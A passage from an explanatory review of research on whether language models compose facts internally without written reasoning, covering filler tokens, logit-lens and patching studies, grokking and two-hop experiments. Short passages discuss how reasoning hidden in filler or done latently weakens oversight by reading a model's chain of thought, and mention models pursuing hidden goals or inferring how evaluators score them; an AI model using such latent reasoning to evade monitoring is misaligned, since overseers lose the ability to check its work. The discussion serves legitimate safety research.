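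Filler might similarly work by changing how the model interprets the prompt, without the model computing anything at the extra positions. To find out, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, looked inside two large models whose weights are public, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. They first confirmed that filler helped:

| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Add two recalled facts | 21% → 24% | 27% → 35% |
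| Name a letter in the name of a recalled city or element | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve a chain of equations given in the prompt | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Dots worked about as well as counting, while numbers or letters in scrambled order helped less. Filler placed before the question did not help. This fits the idea that the model uses the filler positions for computation, since those positions can only process a question that comes before them. However, a third large model, Qwen 3 480B, gained only a little on the letter task and nothing on addition.

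The researchers then used the logit lens, which treats a hidden state from a middle layer as if it came from the last layer and shows which token it would produce. Suppose the question asks for the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon. The first number, 74, tended to appear at the first few filler positions and the second, 6, at later ones. The sum, 80, appeared only in the last layers, just before the answer.

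When DeepSeek V3 got such a question wrong, both numbers were usually still readable inside the network, but their sum was not. The model had recalled the facts but failed to combine them. This is direct evidence of the failure that the compositionality gap measures from a model's answers.

A number that appears in a hidden state might not affect the answer. To test this, Brauer and colleagues copied the stored vectors at the filler positions from one question into another. Both questions asked the model to add the same number to a recalled fact, but the facts were different. With 100 dots, the copying raised the first question's answer from about 96th to 11th place among the model's candidate answers to the second, which shows that the filler positions influence the answer. The model gave the first question's answer only 13% of the time.

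On the equations, the intermediate values emerged in the same order from lower to higher layers with filler as without it, but across many more positions. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value instead appeared just before the model wrote it down. The filler runs therefore looked more like an ordinary pass with extra room for computation than a hidden chain of thought. This comparison isn't conclusive, because it covers a single task and relies on a visual pattern.

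Filler also weakens the case for supervising models by reading their reasoning, because a reader learns nothing from dots. But people with access to the hidden states can recover much of what the model computed. An automatic procedure that used another language model to interpret its output identified the intermediate values in 82 to 94% of cases. These values were single numbers or names, and nobody had trained the models to conceal them.

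### Adding facts is easier than chaining them

A question can require several facts without requiring several hops. "The atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon" requires two facts, but neither depends on the other, so a model can look up both in the same layers and then add them. If a question asks for the motto of the state whose number matches selenium's atomic number, the model needs the atomic number to find the state and the state to find the motto, so the three lookups must happen in order.

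To compare recalling several facts with chaining them, Greenblatt asked models to add the answers to several single-hop questions, such as the age at which Rosalind Franklin died and the number of crusades to the Holy Land. Models were better at adding a given number of facts than at chaining the same number of hops. The difference was smaller than Greenblatt had expected, so recalling many facts at once is itself difficult for models.

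A small factual error also affects a sum less than a chain. If a model gets an age wrong by one year, its sum is also wrong by one, but in a chain the same mistake leads to a different state or laureate, and then to an unrelated final answer. When Gemini 3 Pro had six facts to add, 75% of its answers were within 10 of the correct total, which was typically close to 300.

Another pair of tests shows how much a single dependent step can cost. The first asks for the sum of two facts. The second asks which element has that sum as its atomic number, which adds one lookup that has to wait for the addition:

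| Model | Give the sum | Name the element with that number |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler | 89.0% | 36.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with five repeats | 85.7% | 7.3% |

The two tests don't draw on exactly the same facts, because the harder one excludes atomic numbers from the sum. But Opus 4.5 almost never fails to name an element when given its number, so most of the drop must come from having to work out the number first.

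These tests grew out of a prediction by the AI researcher Leo Gao. In January 2023, Gao suggested that language models would continue to struggle to compose facts without a chain of thought, and he posted two questions on the prediction market Manifold to test this. The easier one was whether, by 2026, models could add uranium's atomic number to the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died. In the harder one, models had to name the element whose atomic number equals Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube.

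Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro got the easier question right in all 128 attempts. On the harder one, Gemini 3 Pro was right about 80% of the time with filler and 20% without. Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 failed every time. Greenblatt concluded that the prediction was wrong and that both markets should resolve to "yes".

This is clear for the easier question, but that question only requires adding two facts that a model can recall side by side. The harder question contains a real chain, and only one of these models could answer it, with help from filler and worked examples that the market's rules may not have allowed. Even this question is easier than most of its kind, because everyone knows how many faces a cube has. Gao was wrong that models would remain unable to do this, though most still struggled with chains at the start of 2026.

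### Recalling the facts or reading them

Long chains could fail because of the number of steps or because the model has to recall the facts. Greenblatt separated the two by giving Opus 4.5 a table for each hop, such as a list of physics Nobel winners by year, so that the model only had to find the right row in each. When the prompt repeated the question and tables, the model answered every two- and three-hop question correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop questions. From memory, it had answered fewer than a third of the two-hop questions. The model can therefore follow several dependent steps in one pass when each only requires matching a row, so recall must account for much of the difficulty.

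A larger comparison, *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026), supports the same conclusion. Its questions, such as "In what year was the director of *Jaws* born?", each rely on a chain of one to six facts from Wikidata. The researchers tested versions of DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, all models with public weights, with reasoning switched off. For questions answered from memory, they counted only chains in which the model knew every hop.

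| Where the facts came from | Two hops | Longer chains |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 37–64% | At most 12% from four hops |
| Prompt, with invented names | 100% | At least 94% at three hops, 4–29% at six |
| Prompt, with real names | not given here | 36–71% at six hops |

The invented names prevented the models from using memory, and 16 other chains with the same relations made it hard to guess which facts mattered. Models did best with real names, when they could use both memory and the supplied facts.

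The scores from memory may be too high, because Detkov and colleagues removed chains in which Wikidata directly links entities that are not neighbours in the chain, but did not search ordinary text for such links. For example, many articles about *Jaws* could mention when its director was born.

Models can still fail at some kinds of question when the facts are in the prompt. The researchers also gave models a list of connections among 50 to 60 randomly labelled points. The models could nearly always name a point directly connected to a given one, but they could name a point exactly two connections away only 9 to 40% of the time. A question about the director of *Jaws* specifies which relation to follow at each step, whereas with a list of unlabelled connections the model has to find the route itself. Smaller models have trouble even with simple chains in the prompt, as the birth-year test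 in *Physics of Language Models* showed.

Greenblatt's figures cover models available by January 2026, and at least one later model can follow longer chains. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol each attempted 24 handwritten puzzles at least 20 times, without producing any reasoning tokens. To solve one puzzle, a model had to identify the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname, and name the element with that atomic number. Astra was right every time and Sol 30% of the time. When Belgrade was not named but described as the farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube, Astra fell to 70% and Sol to zero. When the Danube was also replaced by a description, the longest river through Albert Einstein's birthplace, Astra fell to 20%.

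These puzzles are few and differ from Greenblatt's questions, so the scores are not directly comparable. But Astra solved some chains of four or five hops, while every model in Greenblatt's test was close to guessing at those lengths.

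## How a network joins two facts, and where the join fails

When a model failed to add two atomic numbers, Brauer and colleagues could usually read both numbers inside the network, but not their sum. Similar methods can follow a two-hop question through the layers. Biran and colleagues did this for six models from 2023 and 2024. When a model correctly completes "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", their results suggest three stages:

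1. In the early layers, the hidden state at the word "Imagine" comes to represent John Lennon. This is the first position where the model has seen the whole phrase "the performer of Imagine".
2. In the middle layers, information about Lennon moves to the last word, "is". The part of each layer called attention does this, by letting one position draw on earlier ones.
3. In later layers, the hidden state at "is" comes to represent Yoko Ono, and the model outputs her name.

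### Reading hidden states and changing them

The simplest tool for finding such stages is the logit lens, which Brauer and colleagues used to read hidden states in the middle layers. After the last layer, a model compares its final vector with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary to give that token a score, or logit. The logit lens makes the same comparison with an earlier hidden state. It often gives sensible results because each layer adds to the vector it receives instead of replacing it, so the vectors stay in roughly the same format.

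But the logit lens shows only single tokens, and it can miss information that early layers hold in another form. Biran and colleagues therefore used Patchscopes, a method that uses the model to express a hidden state in words. They gave the model a second prompt, taken from the original Patchscopes paper, which lists names with short descriptions, such as "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East", and ends with the letter x. They replaced the hidden state at the x with the one they wanted to read. If the model continued with "John Lennon", they counted that hidden state as representing him.

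Brauer and colleagues copied vectors from one question into another using activation patching, which tests whether the information in a hidden state affects the output. *PatchLens* (2026) explains the method with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". An experimenter runs the first prompt and saves its hidden states, then runs the second, which gives "Rome". The experimenter then reruns the Colosseum prompt, replacing one hidden state with the one saved from the same layer and position in the Eiffel Tower run. If the output shifts towards "Paris", the saved hidden state carried information about the location.

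The method has several other names, including causal tracing, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) shows that patching one place at a time can miss effects that depend on two places together, so a negative result doesn't prove that a place has no effect.

### A bridge that arrives too late

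Biran and colleagues studied why models fail on two-hop questions when they can answer each hop separately. They built 82,020 questions from Wikidata. For each model, they removed the questions it could guess, then compared a group it got right with a group it got wrong despite knowing both facts. The groups had 172 to 656 questions.

The first hop went about equally well in the successes and the failures. Patchscopes found the bridge entity at the end of the first hop in 46 to 75% of the successes, depending on the model, and in 41 to 78% of the failures. The final answer was readable at the last word in 71 to 86% of the successes but only 33 to 65% of the failures. The model therefore seems to go wrong mostly after it has found the bridge entity.

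Timing may be part of the problem. These are the average layers at which each stage first appeared in Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers:

| Stage | Model answered correctly | Model answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge entity readable at the end of the first hop | 8.9 | 11.9 |
| Information moves to the last word | 10.2 | 7.5 |
| Final answer readable at the last word | 13.5 | 17.2 |

In the failures, the bridge entity appeared three layers later than in the successes, after information had already started moving to the last word. The researchers detected this movement partly by blocking attention between the two positions, seven layers at a time, and checking the output. For failures they counted any change in the output, a looser test than the one for successes, which could make the movement seem earlier than it was.

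Llama 3 8B also had the longest delay. The bridge entity appeared later in failures in four of the six models, though by only 0.2 layers in one of them. In the other two it appeared slightly earlier, so lateness can't explain every failure.

The researchers tested the idea more directly with a method they call back-patching. They ran a question, saved a hidden state from one layer, and ran the question again with that state inserted at the same token position in an earlier layer. This lets the model process a partial result with layers it has already passed through. If the early layers store the fact about Lennon's spouse and the later ones don't, the model may be able to retrieve it on the second run.

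Back-patching at the end of the first hop corrected between 32% (Llama 2 13B) and 66% (Pythia 6.9B) of the failures. At the last word, where the second hop takes place, it corrected between 36% and 62%. All four Llama models did slightly better with back-patching at the last word.

These figures are upper limits on what back-patching could achieve in practice. Biran and colleagues tried many pairs of layers and counted a question as corrected if any pair produced the right answer. A model with 32 layers has almost 500 such pairs, so some of the corrections may be luck. Nobody would know in advance which pair to use, and the researchers expected a chain of thought to work far better for getting correct answers. Still, the experiment shows that many of these failures do not come from missing knowledge, since the same weights can produce the answer when the partial result passes through some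 of them twice.

### Two routes to the same answer

In Biran and colleagues' account, the model finds the bridge entity on the way to the answer. Khandelwal and Pavlick found that this is only one of two routes. Nine of their 18 tasks, such as finding the birth year of a song's artist, use facts. The rest involve arithmetic, translating a word's opposite, reversing a shortened word, or naming a colour after shifting its hue. Each prompt contains ten examples and a new input, but no description of the task. For instance, after ten songs paired with years, a model gets "Heartbreak Hotel" and should answer 1935, the year Elvis Presley was born.

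They first confirmed that more recent models still have a compositionality gap. On four of the tasks, with 100 examples each, these were the shares of combined questions that models got wrong among those for which they could do every hop:

| Models compared | Gap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, from 1 to 405 billion parameters | 72% → 39% |
| OLMo 2, from 1 to 32 billion parameters | 74% → 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3, then the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 | 41% → 31% |
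| GPT-4o, then the reasoning model o4-mini | 49% → 18% |

Unlike in Press and colleagues' results for GPT-3, larger models did better, but the gains shrank with size, and Llama 3 did not improve between 70 and 405 billion parameters. The bare format causes part of the gap, because a model has to work out the task from the examples. When the prompt stated the task, the gap shrank faster with size, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama came much closer to closing it.

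Khandelwal and Pavlick used the logit lens on Llama 3 3B to look for the intermediate value when the model answered correctly. They scored the value by its best rank among all tokens at any layer, with 1 for first, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. When the model translated the opposite of a word into Spanish, the English opposite usually appeared before the Spanish word. When it gave the birth year of a film's director, the director's name almost never appeared. In 82% of examples across the tasks, the score was either below 0.1 or at least 0.5, so the model usually seemed either to go through the intermediate value or to reach the answer without it.

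The route a model took had little to do with its accuracy. Models often answered correctly without any visible intermediate value, and often had a visible one when they answered wrongly. A model can fail after completing the first hop, as Biran and colleagues also found.

A simple geometric property of the task did predict the route. A model has one set of vectors for the tokens it reads and another for the tokens it can output. For each task, Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for a single vector that could be added to an input's vector to give a result close to the correct answer's output vector. They fitted it on 100 examples and tested it on the others. The better this worked, the less often the intermediate value appeared. In Llama 3 3B, how well it worked accounted for 65% of the variation between tasks (r² = 0.65), and results for four other models were similar.

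This suggests that a model goes straight to the answer when training has made the two-step relation easy to represent as one step. But the evidence is limited, because the correlation for Llama 3 3B rests on 12 tasks, three of which differ only in the language of the translation. It also fell to 0.30 when the researchers used a form of Patchscopes instead of the logit lens. A good fit may also partly reflect how similar the answers are. If all birth years have similar vectors, a single shift could land near all of them without identifying the right one.

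The "direct" route is also hard to establish, because the logit lens can miss an intermediate value that is present. Khandelwal and Pavlick therefore patched hidden states between tasks with the same first step, for example from a prompt for one word's opposite in German into a prompt for another word's opposite in Spanish. When the lens had shown the English opposite, the patch strongly suppressed the original Spanish answer and made the Spanish word for the other prompt's opposite more likely, so the intermediate value was influencing the answer. The effects were smaller for questions about products and companies, but still larger when the lens had found an intermediate value than when it had not.

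A model can also use both routes at once. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They built a simplified stand-in for the model from 30 million features, which are patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept, and traced how the features influenced one another.

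Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, while the word "capital" activated features that favour naming a capital city. Together, these made "Austin" more likely. But the Dallas features also linked directly to "Austin", without going through Texas.

The researchers then suppressed the Texas features in Claude itself and activated those for California, and the model gave "Sacramento" a probability of 97%. Substituting Georgia produced "Atlanta", and substituting the Byzantine Empire produced "Constantinople", although places outside the United States required a stronger intervention. The intermediate step of identifying the state therefore affected the answer, even though the model also had a shortcut.

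A model can therefore use both composition and memorisation to produce an answer. But this study examines one very familiar example in detail, so it can't show how often models do this. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Composition that appears long after memorisation

Nobody outside the company knows exactly what a commercial model was trained on, so it is hard to tell why the model takes one route or the other. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, avoided this problem by training small transformers from scratch on an invented world with 2,000 entities and 200 kinds of relation. Each entity had 20 facts, making 40,000 in total. The model had eight layers, and each entity and relation was a single token. In this format, the Lennon question would be "Imagine, performer,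 spouse".

The model trained on every single-hop fact, but only 95% of the facts, the in-distribution facts, could also appear in two-hop training examples. The model saw the other 5%, the out-of-distribution facts, only on their own. The researchers then tested it on new two-hop questions that combined either two in-distribution facts or two out-of-distribution facts.

After about 14,000 training steps, the model answered over 99% of its training examples correctly, but at most 9.2% of the new questions about in-distribution facts. It had memorised the answers. With about 50 times as much training, it answered these new questions almost perfectly. Such improvement long after a model has fitted its training data is called grokking. On out-of-distribution facts, the model made no progress even after 2 million steps.

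Using the logit lens and causal tracing, Wang and colleagues found that the fully trained model had retrieved the bridge entity by layer 5 and held it at the position of the first relation. The layers above then used it to look up the second fact. This second lookup developed later in training than the first. Before grokking, the bridge entity was already readable at layer 5, but changing the hidden state there had little effect on the answer.

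Their explanation for the change is that composing takes less storage than memorising. The argument can be worked through with the numbers from one of their settings, where the model trained on 7.2 two-hop examples for each in-distribution fact:

- There are 38,000 in-distribution and 2,000 out-of-distribution facts, and 7.2 × 38,000 = 273,600 two-hop examples.
- A model that memorises everything has to store 40,000 + 273,600 = 313,600 items.
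- A model that composes needs each fact in its lower layers and, at most, a second copy in its upper layers, which makes no more than 80,000 items.

Training includes a penalty on large weights, which over time favours the solution that needs smaller weights. As expected from this account, a stronger penalty made grokking happen sooner. A higher ratio of two-hop examples to facts also sped it up. At 18 to 1, the model reached 96.7% accuracy on new questions before it had finished fitting its training data. Enlarging the whole dataset at a fixed ratio made little difference.

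The same account explains the failure on out-of-distribution facts. The model needs a second copy of a fact in its upper layers only if that fact serves as a second hop in training. Out-of-distribution facts never serve as second hops in training, so the upper layers have no copy of them to look up.

A second task supports this. Wang and colleagues trained models to compare two entities, for example by age. As in Greenblatt's addition questions, neither fact depends on the other, so the models can look up both in their lower layers. After grokking, they succeeded on out-of-distribution facts too.

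### Which hop breaks

Wang and colleagues' out-of-distribution questions used unpractised facts for both hops, so the results alone couldn't show which hop was at fault. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, separated the two. They built the same kind of world, trained another eight-layer model, and tested it on all four combinations:

| First hop | Second hop | Accuracy on new questions |
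|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | In-distribution | 100% |
| Out-of-distribution | In-distribution | Over 80%, after longer training |
| In-distribution | Out-of-distribution | Close to zero |
| Out-of-distribution | Out-of-distribution | Close to zero |

The model had learned every single-hop fact. If a fact had appeared in training only on its own, the model could use it as the first hop but not as the second. Training ran for 3.5 million steps, so more time is unlikely to help.

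Zhang and colleagues explain this by comparing what the upper layers have to do in each kind of training example. When the model trains on the single fact "John Lennon, spouse, Yoko Ono", the lower layers receive Lennon and "spouse" as input tokens and retrieve Yoko Ono by about layer 5. The upper layers only have to turn that result into an output. In the two-hop question "Imagine, performer, spouse", the lower layers have retrieved only Lennon by that point. The upper layers must combine the hidden state representing Lennon with "spouse" and look up Yoko Ono, which training on the single fact never taught them to do.

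According to this explanation, the first hop works even for out-of-distribution facts, and the upper layers handle single facts differently from second hops. The researchers tested the first claim by patching. In a two-hop question that runs through Lennon, for example, they replaced his hidden state at layer 5 with one from a different single-hop fact, such as that Lennon wrote "Jealous Guy". If the model still answered correctly, the two hidden states were interchangeable. They also made sure that the original question's answer wasn't already present at the position of the second relation.

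Early in training, these swaps usually failed, so the model was representing the same entity differently depending on the fact that led to it. Later, swaps from in-distribution facts began to work, at about the same time as the model began to answer new questions combining them. After that, swaps from out-of-distribution facts also began to work, and the model began to answer questions with an out-of-distribution first hop. Replacing the hidden state with random noise reduced accuracy, which shows that the model was using it.

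This is good evidence that the first hop isn't the problem. The model can get a usable bridge entity from an out-of-distribution fact, and its upper layers can then complete the second hop if the second fact is in-distribution. The swaps show directly that the hidden states are interchangeable, although the fact that the two curves rise together doesn't prove that one causes the other.

To test the second claim, the researchers used a linear probe, a fixed linear transformation that predicts the final layer's hidden state from an earlier layer's. For single facts, the probe worked almost perfectly from layer 5 onwards. For two-hop questions, it worked much less well at layer 5 and improved in the layers above. So by layer 5 the model has essentially finished processing a single fact, but it still has substantial computation left for a two-hop question.

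The probe doesn't show that the upper layers can't do that work for out-of-distribution facts. It measures how simple a transformation is, and any model that finds the answer early should show a simple transformation for single facts.

Researchers found stronger evidence about where the lookups happen by blocking attention from the last relation to the token before it, three layers at a time. For single facts, blocking it in the lower layers greatly reduced accuracy, while blocking it in layers 6 to 8 had little effect. For two-hop questions, blocking it in the lower layers had almost no effect, but blocking it in layers 6 to 8 reduced accuracy to nearly zero. The model therefore looks up a single fact in its lower layers and a second hop in its upper ones.

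Together, the results support a narrower version of the diagnosis, which is that the upper layers can't look up particular facts that training never presented as a second hop. They look up second facts successfully whenever those facts are in-distribution, so they can't have learned only to output an entity that the model has already found. Wang and colleagues would say that the upper layers don't store the missing facts, while Zhang and colleagues say that these layers haven't learned to use an intermediate result to reach them. The probe and the attention experiment fit both explanations, as do Zhang and colleagues' repairs, which train the upper layers on the missing facts or make them share weights with the lower layers.

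These models are far simpler than a commercial language model, and their training data contains unusually many two-hop examples. Zhang and colleagues put the ratio needed for grokking at about 5.4 two-hop examples per fact, and cite an estimate of only 0.5 for the facts behind 2WikiMultihopQA. A large model's training data also states popular facts in many kinds of sentence, so the model may store some of them at several depths. But the small models may still explain why back-patching works in large ones. If a fact is available only in the lower layers, a model that identifies the bridge entity after those layers can't use it to look up the fact unless the entity's representation is sent back to them.

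## How training decides which facts can be combined

Wang et al. and Zhang et al. studied eight-layer models that knew only invented symbols, so ordinary language models might have done better. In *The Two-Hop Curse*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) found much the same failure in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini and in two models with public weights, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct and Llama 3 8B Instruct.

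The researchers fine-tuned each model on 693 invented triplets, written out in plain English. Each triplet gives a person, that person's spouse and the spouse's birthplace, as in (Russ, Hay, Showing). For 450 triplets, the training set included both single-hop questions and the two-hop question, answered once directly and once with a chain of thought. For the other 243, it included only the single-hop questions. With 30 wordings of each item, the training set had 68,580 questions and answers. The first group gave the models a chance to learn how to combine facts, and two-hop questions about the second group tested whether they had learned to do so.

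The models recalled the individual facts almost perfectly and could usually combine them with a chain of thought, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. The two models with public weights gave the correct city about the same probability as a city taken from another question, so they weren't close to the right answer.

However, the training did little to encourage composition. Each complete triplet supplied one two-hop question for two facts. That ratio of 0.5 is about a tenth of what Zhang and colleagues estimate grokking needs. Training also made only one pass through the data.

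Balesni and colleagues tried two ways of forcing the models to combine facts. In the first, they made the models store the first fact of each chain in lower layers than the second. This should have helped if the only problem was that second facts were stored too low, but accuracy stayed at chance.

In the second, they trained the middle layers to represent the bridge entity. The model normally learns by reducing its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the training text. The researchers added a penalty:

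total loss = normal loss + c × bridge loss

The constant c sets the penalty's weight. One version of the bridge loss was low when the logit lens could read "Hay" from the middle hidden state, and another was low when that state resembled the vector the model uses for "Hay" as an input word. The models learned to represent the bridge entities of the training questions but not those of the test questions, so this experiment can't show whether finding the bridge would have been enough to answer them. The penalty also didn't encourage the model to use the bridge entity after finding it.

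The researchers suspect that the model represents a name differently as an output than as an input. Training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches the model to produce Hay as an output, while training on "Hay was born in Showing" teaches it to recall a birthplace when Hay is the input. A two-hop question needs the output of the first lookup to serve as the input to the second, which may not work if the two representations differ. Writing the name down solves this, because the model then reads it as an ordinary input.

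Models did better when the training documents put the two facts next to each other, as in "Russ is married to Hay. Hay was born in Showing." But this is weak evidence of composition, since a model trained on such a document also learns to associate Russ directly with Showing. Inserting details about the couple's heights and hobbies between the two facts made little difference. Inserting facts about ten other couples reduced accuracy to chance, although models still gave the correct city a higher probability than a random one.

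### Joining a new fact to an old one

In 2025 Balesni and colleagues revised and retitled their paper, adding an experiment that changed its conclusion. They taught Llama 3 8B Instruct only the first fact of each chain, for example, that the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. The model had already learned the second fact, that Martin Odersky created Scala, in pretraining. They built 17 datasets of this kind, each with about 20 invented facts, on subjects such as programming languages and countries of birth.

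The models learned over 99% of the new facts and knew about 65% of the old ones. Without a chain of thought, they answered roughly 20% of the two-hop questions correctly, clearly above chance but at most about 31% of the questions for which they knew the second fact. Still, they must have learned how to combine such facts before the experiment began, because Nadia doesn't exist, so no document could have linked her to Odersky, and the fine-tuning included no two-hop examples.

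In the first version of the paper, Balesni and colleagues described a complete failure to combine separately learned facts. They suggested that this might be a fundamental limitation, like the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" can't answer questions that go from B to A. They also tested nine existing models on Biran and colleagues' questions about real facts, and found that the models failed every question in more than half of the categories when they had to answer directly. In the revision, Balesni and colleagues conclude that language models can do latent two-hop reasoning, but warn that a model can look better at it than it is when the facts appear together in its training data, and worse when it learned them in an artificial way.

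The change weakens the case for overseeing models by reading their reasoning. The first version had suggested that models might find it harder to pursue hidden goals if they needed to write out their steps. A success rate of 20% in a model with 8 billion parameters rules out the strongest form of that argument.

Two-hop trivia may also be a poor test of the reasoning that matters for oversight. A model inferring how its evaluators will score it, for instance, may have most of the relevant facts in its prompt. Balesni and colleagues therefore suggest testing directly whether agents can complete harmful tasks without written reasoning.

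### Exposure during pretraining

A model may need to learn to combine facts while it is first storing them, before any fine-tuning. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* tests this by controlling the whole of pretraining. It trains small GPT-2-type models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, with five versions of each biography. Each person has six attributes, such as a birthday and an employer, plus one friend and one enemy.

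Some of these people, the exposed group, also appeared in other pretraining text, most of which combined two facts about them. The held-out group appeared only in the biographies. Each person's friends and enemies came from that person's own group. After pretraining, the researchers fine-tuned the models on questions about 75% of the exposed group, then tested them on questions about the remaining 25% and the held-out group.

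Without the additional text, the models answered up to 97% of single-hop questions about the held-out group but only about 1% of two-hop questions. Adding two-hop questions to the fine-tuning raised two-hop accuracy to 8% for the exposed group and left it at 1% for the held-out group. Larger models, with up to 774 million parameters, did no better on the held-out group.

The researchers then tried nine formats for the additional text. Some used English sentences, some used bare triplets, and some used both. Explicit formats named the friend in the middle of the chain and implicit ones left the name out. Five of the nine show the pattern:

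| Additional pretraining text | Two-hop, exposed | Two-hop, held-out | Single-hop, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single facts as triplets | 1% | 1% | 97% |
| Two-hop sentences that name the friend | 2% | 2% | 89% |
| Two-hop sentences that leave the name out | 54% | 1% | 75% |
| Two-hop triplets that leave the name out | 71% | 1% | 40% |
| All four kinds of two-hop text | 76% | 1% | 82% |

Naming the friend did not help by itself. This makes sense if the second lookup is the hard part, because a model that has just read the friend's name can treat the rest of the sentence as a single-hop fact. It then gets no practice at looking up the birthday of a friend it has identified only internally.

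The last column shows that adding the two-hop text, which reduced biographies to 30% of the training mixture, also made the models remember the held-out group less well. Forgetting could therefore explain some of the failures, but not all of them. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a Llama-style network, the two-hop triplets without names left single-hop accuracy for the held-out group at 99%, and two-hop accuracy was still 1%.

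The successes are harder to interpret because the model may have been recalling some of the answers. The questions about the exposed group were new to it, but the additional text had stated two-hop facts about the same people. Three-hop accuracy also stayed at 1 to 2% in every format, even for the exposed group. The researchers suspect that the models learned associations tied to particular people instead of a general way of combining facts.

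### What a fact needs before it can come second

A held-out person's friend was also held out, so the study can't show which hop failed. Zhang and colleagues traced the failure in their small models to the second hop. All these failures might therefore have the same explanation, which is that a model can use a fact as the second hop only if training included examples where that fact was the step after an unnamed bridge entity.

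Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, tested most directly how training affects which facts a model can combine. They chose certain facts and removed every two-hop training example in which those facts came second, but kept examples in which they came first. The model then failed on new questions that needed the chosen facts as the second hop, even when training also included each fact on its own. Its other answers were unaffected. The more often a fact came second in training, the sooner the model could use it in new questions.

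So a fact's position in the chain matters, not just whether it appeared in a multi-hop example, at least in small models trained on symbols.

Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, found an even stricter rule. They trained models of up to 15 million parameters on invented people with 17 kinds of relation, and withheld different parts of the two-hop questions from training. If a fact had never come first in a two-hop question during training, the model could not use it as the first hop. Ye and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both found that models began to use such facts as first hops after long training. Johnston and colleagues' models never did, perhaps because they were smaller and close to the limit of what they could store.

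Johnston and colleagues also estimated how much storage composition takes. Earlier work had found that a transformer can memorise about 2 bits of information per parameter. The most that their two-hop models learned came close to this limit if every fact was counted twice, once for each hop. With a chain of thought, the results fitted one copy of each fact. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' explanation, in which the upper layers need their own copy of a fact. But the evidence is indirect, because the models' limit is uncertain. On single-hop questions, where the method should be most reliable, the models reached only about 1.6 bits per parameter.

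Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, show that the account is too strict. They used the same kind of invented world as Wang and colleagues. In the single fact "John Lennon, spouse, Yoko Ono", the word "spouse" is in second place, but in the two-hop question "Imagine, performer, spouse" it is in third. Venuto and Venuto therefore also presented each single fact with a meaningless placeholder in front, which moved the fact into the position it would have as a second hop. They added no two-hop examples.

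In their main experiment, with 200 entities, accuracy on two-hop questions about out-of-distribution facts rose from near zero to complete success, after long training. These facts had never followed an unnamed bridge entity. Three further experiments narrowed down what made the difference:

- When only the out-of-distribution facts appeared in the new position, the model could not combine them.
- When all the in-distribution facts but only some of the out-of-distribution facts did, the model succeeded on only some of the questions.
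- When training contained no two-hop examples at all, the model could not answer any kind of new two-hop question.

The model therefore needs some two-hop examples to learn the procedure, and the in-distribution facts seem to link that procedure to the new format. The model can then apply the procedure to any other fact in the same format. More accurately, training has to make a fact available to the part of the network that does the second lookup. Using the fact as a continuation does this, but it isn't the only way. It is unclear how the placeholder trick would work in ordinary English, where the parts of a fact have no fixed positions.

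### Longer chains need far more examples

A fact that has often served as a continuation may still not be usable in a longer chain. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained a GPT-2 model with questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" Their larger dataset had 500 people, arranged in five levels of 100. Each person below the top level had 20 relations, all leading to people one level up, and every question started with someone at the bottom level. They trained the model on every individual fact and a random sample of the possible questions, then tested it on the questions left out.

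The researchers increased the number of training questions in steps until the model got more than 80% of the test questions right:

| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions at the first success | Share of possible questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 40,000 | 20,000 (the smallest number tried) | 50% |
| Three | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| Four | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% |

With half as many training questions, the model got only 5% of the three-hop questions and 6% of the four-hop questions right. Each added hop required about ten times as many training questions, although these made up a smaller share of all possible questions.

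These figures show that it is not sufficient for a fact to serve as a continuation in training. Each level has 100 × 20 = 2,000 facts, so 20,000 training questions use each relevant fact about ten times on average, in the same position as in the test. That was enough for near-perfect accuracy at two hops, but accuracy at three and four hops was 2 to 3%, compared with 1% for guessing among 100 people.

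Yao and colleagues traced the growing need for training questions to the number of possible sequences of relations. When every four-hop question began with the same two relations, 20,000 training questions were enough, even though the chains were just as long. Ordinary text probably contains only a small fraction of the possible sequences. A phrase like "his wife's brother" is common, but most random sequences of four relations would never occur.

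The order of training also made a large difference. When the model learned two-hop questions first, then three-hop, then four-hop, it needed only 100,000 four-hop questions on top of the easier ones, instead of 2 million. Mixing in the easier questions from the start helped much less. The researchers found that the model first learned to look up the early hops in its lower layers, then added the later hops in the layers above.

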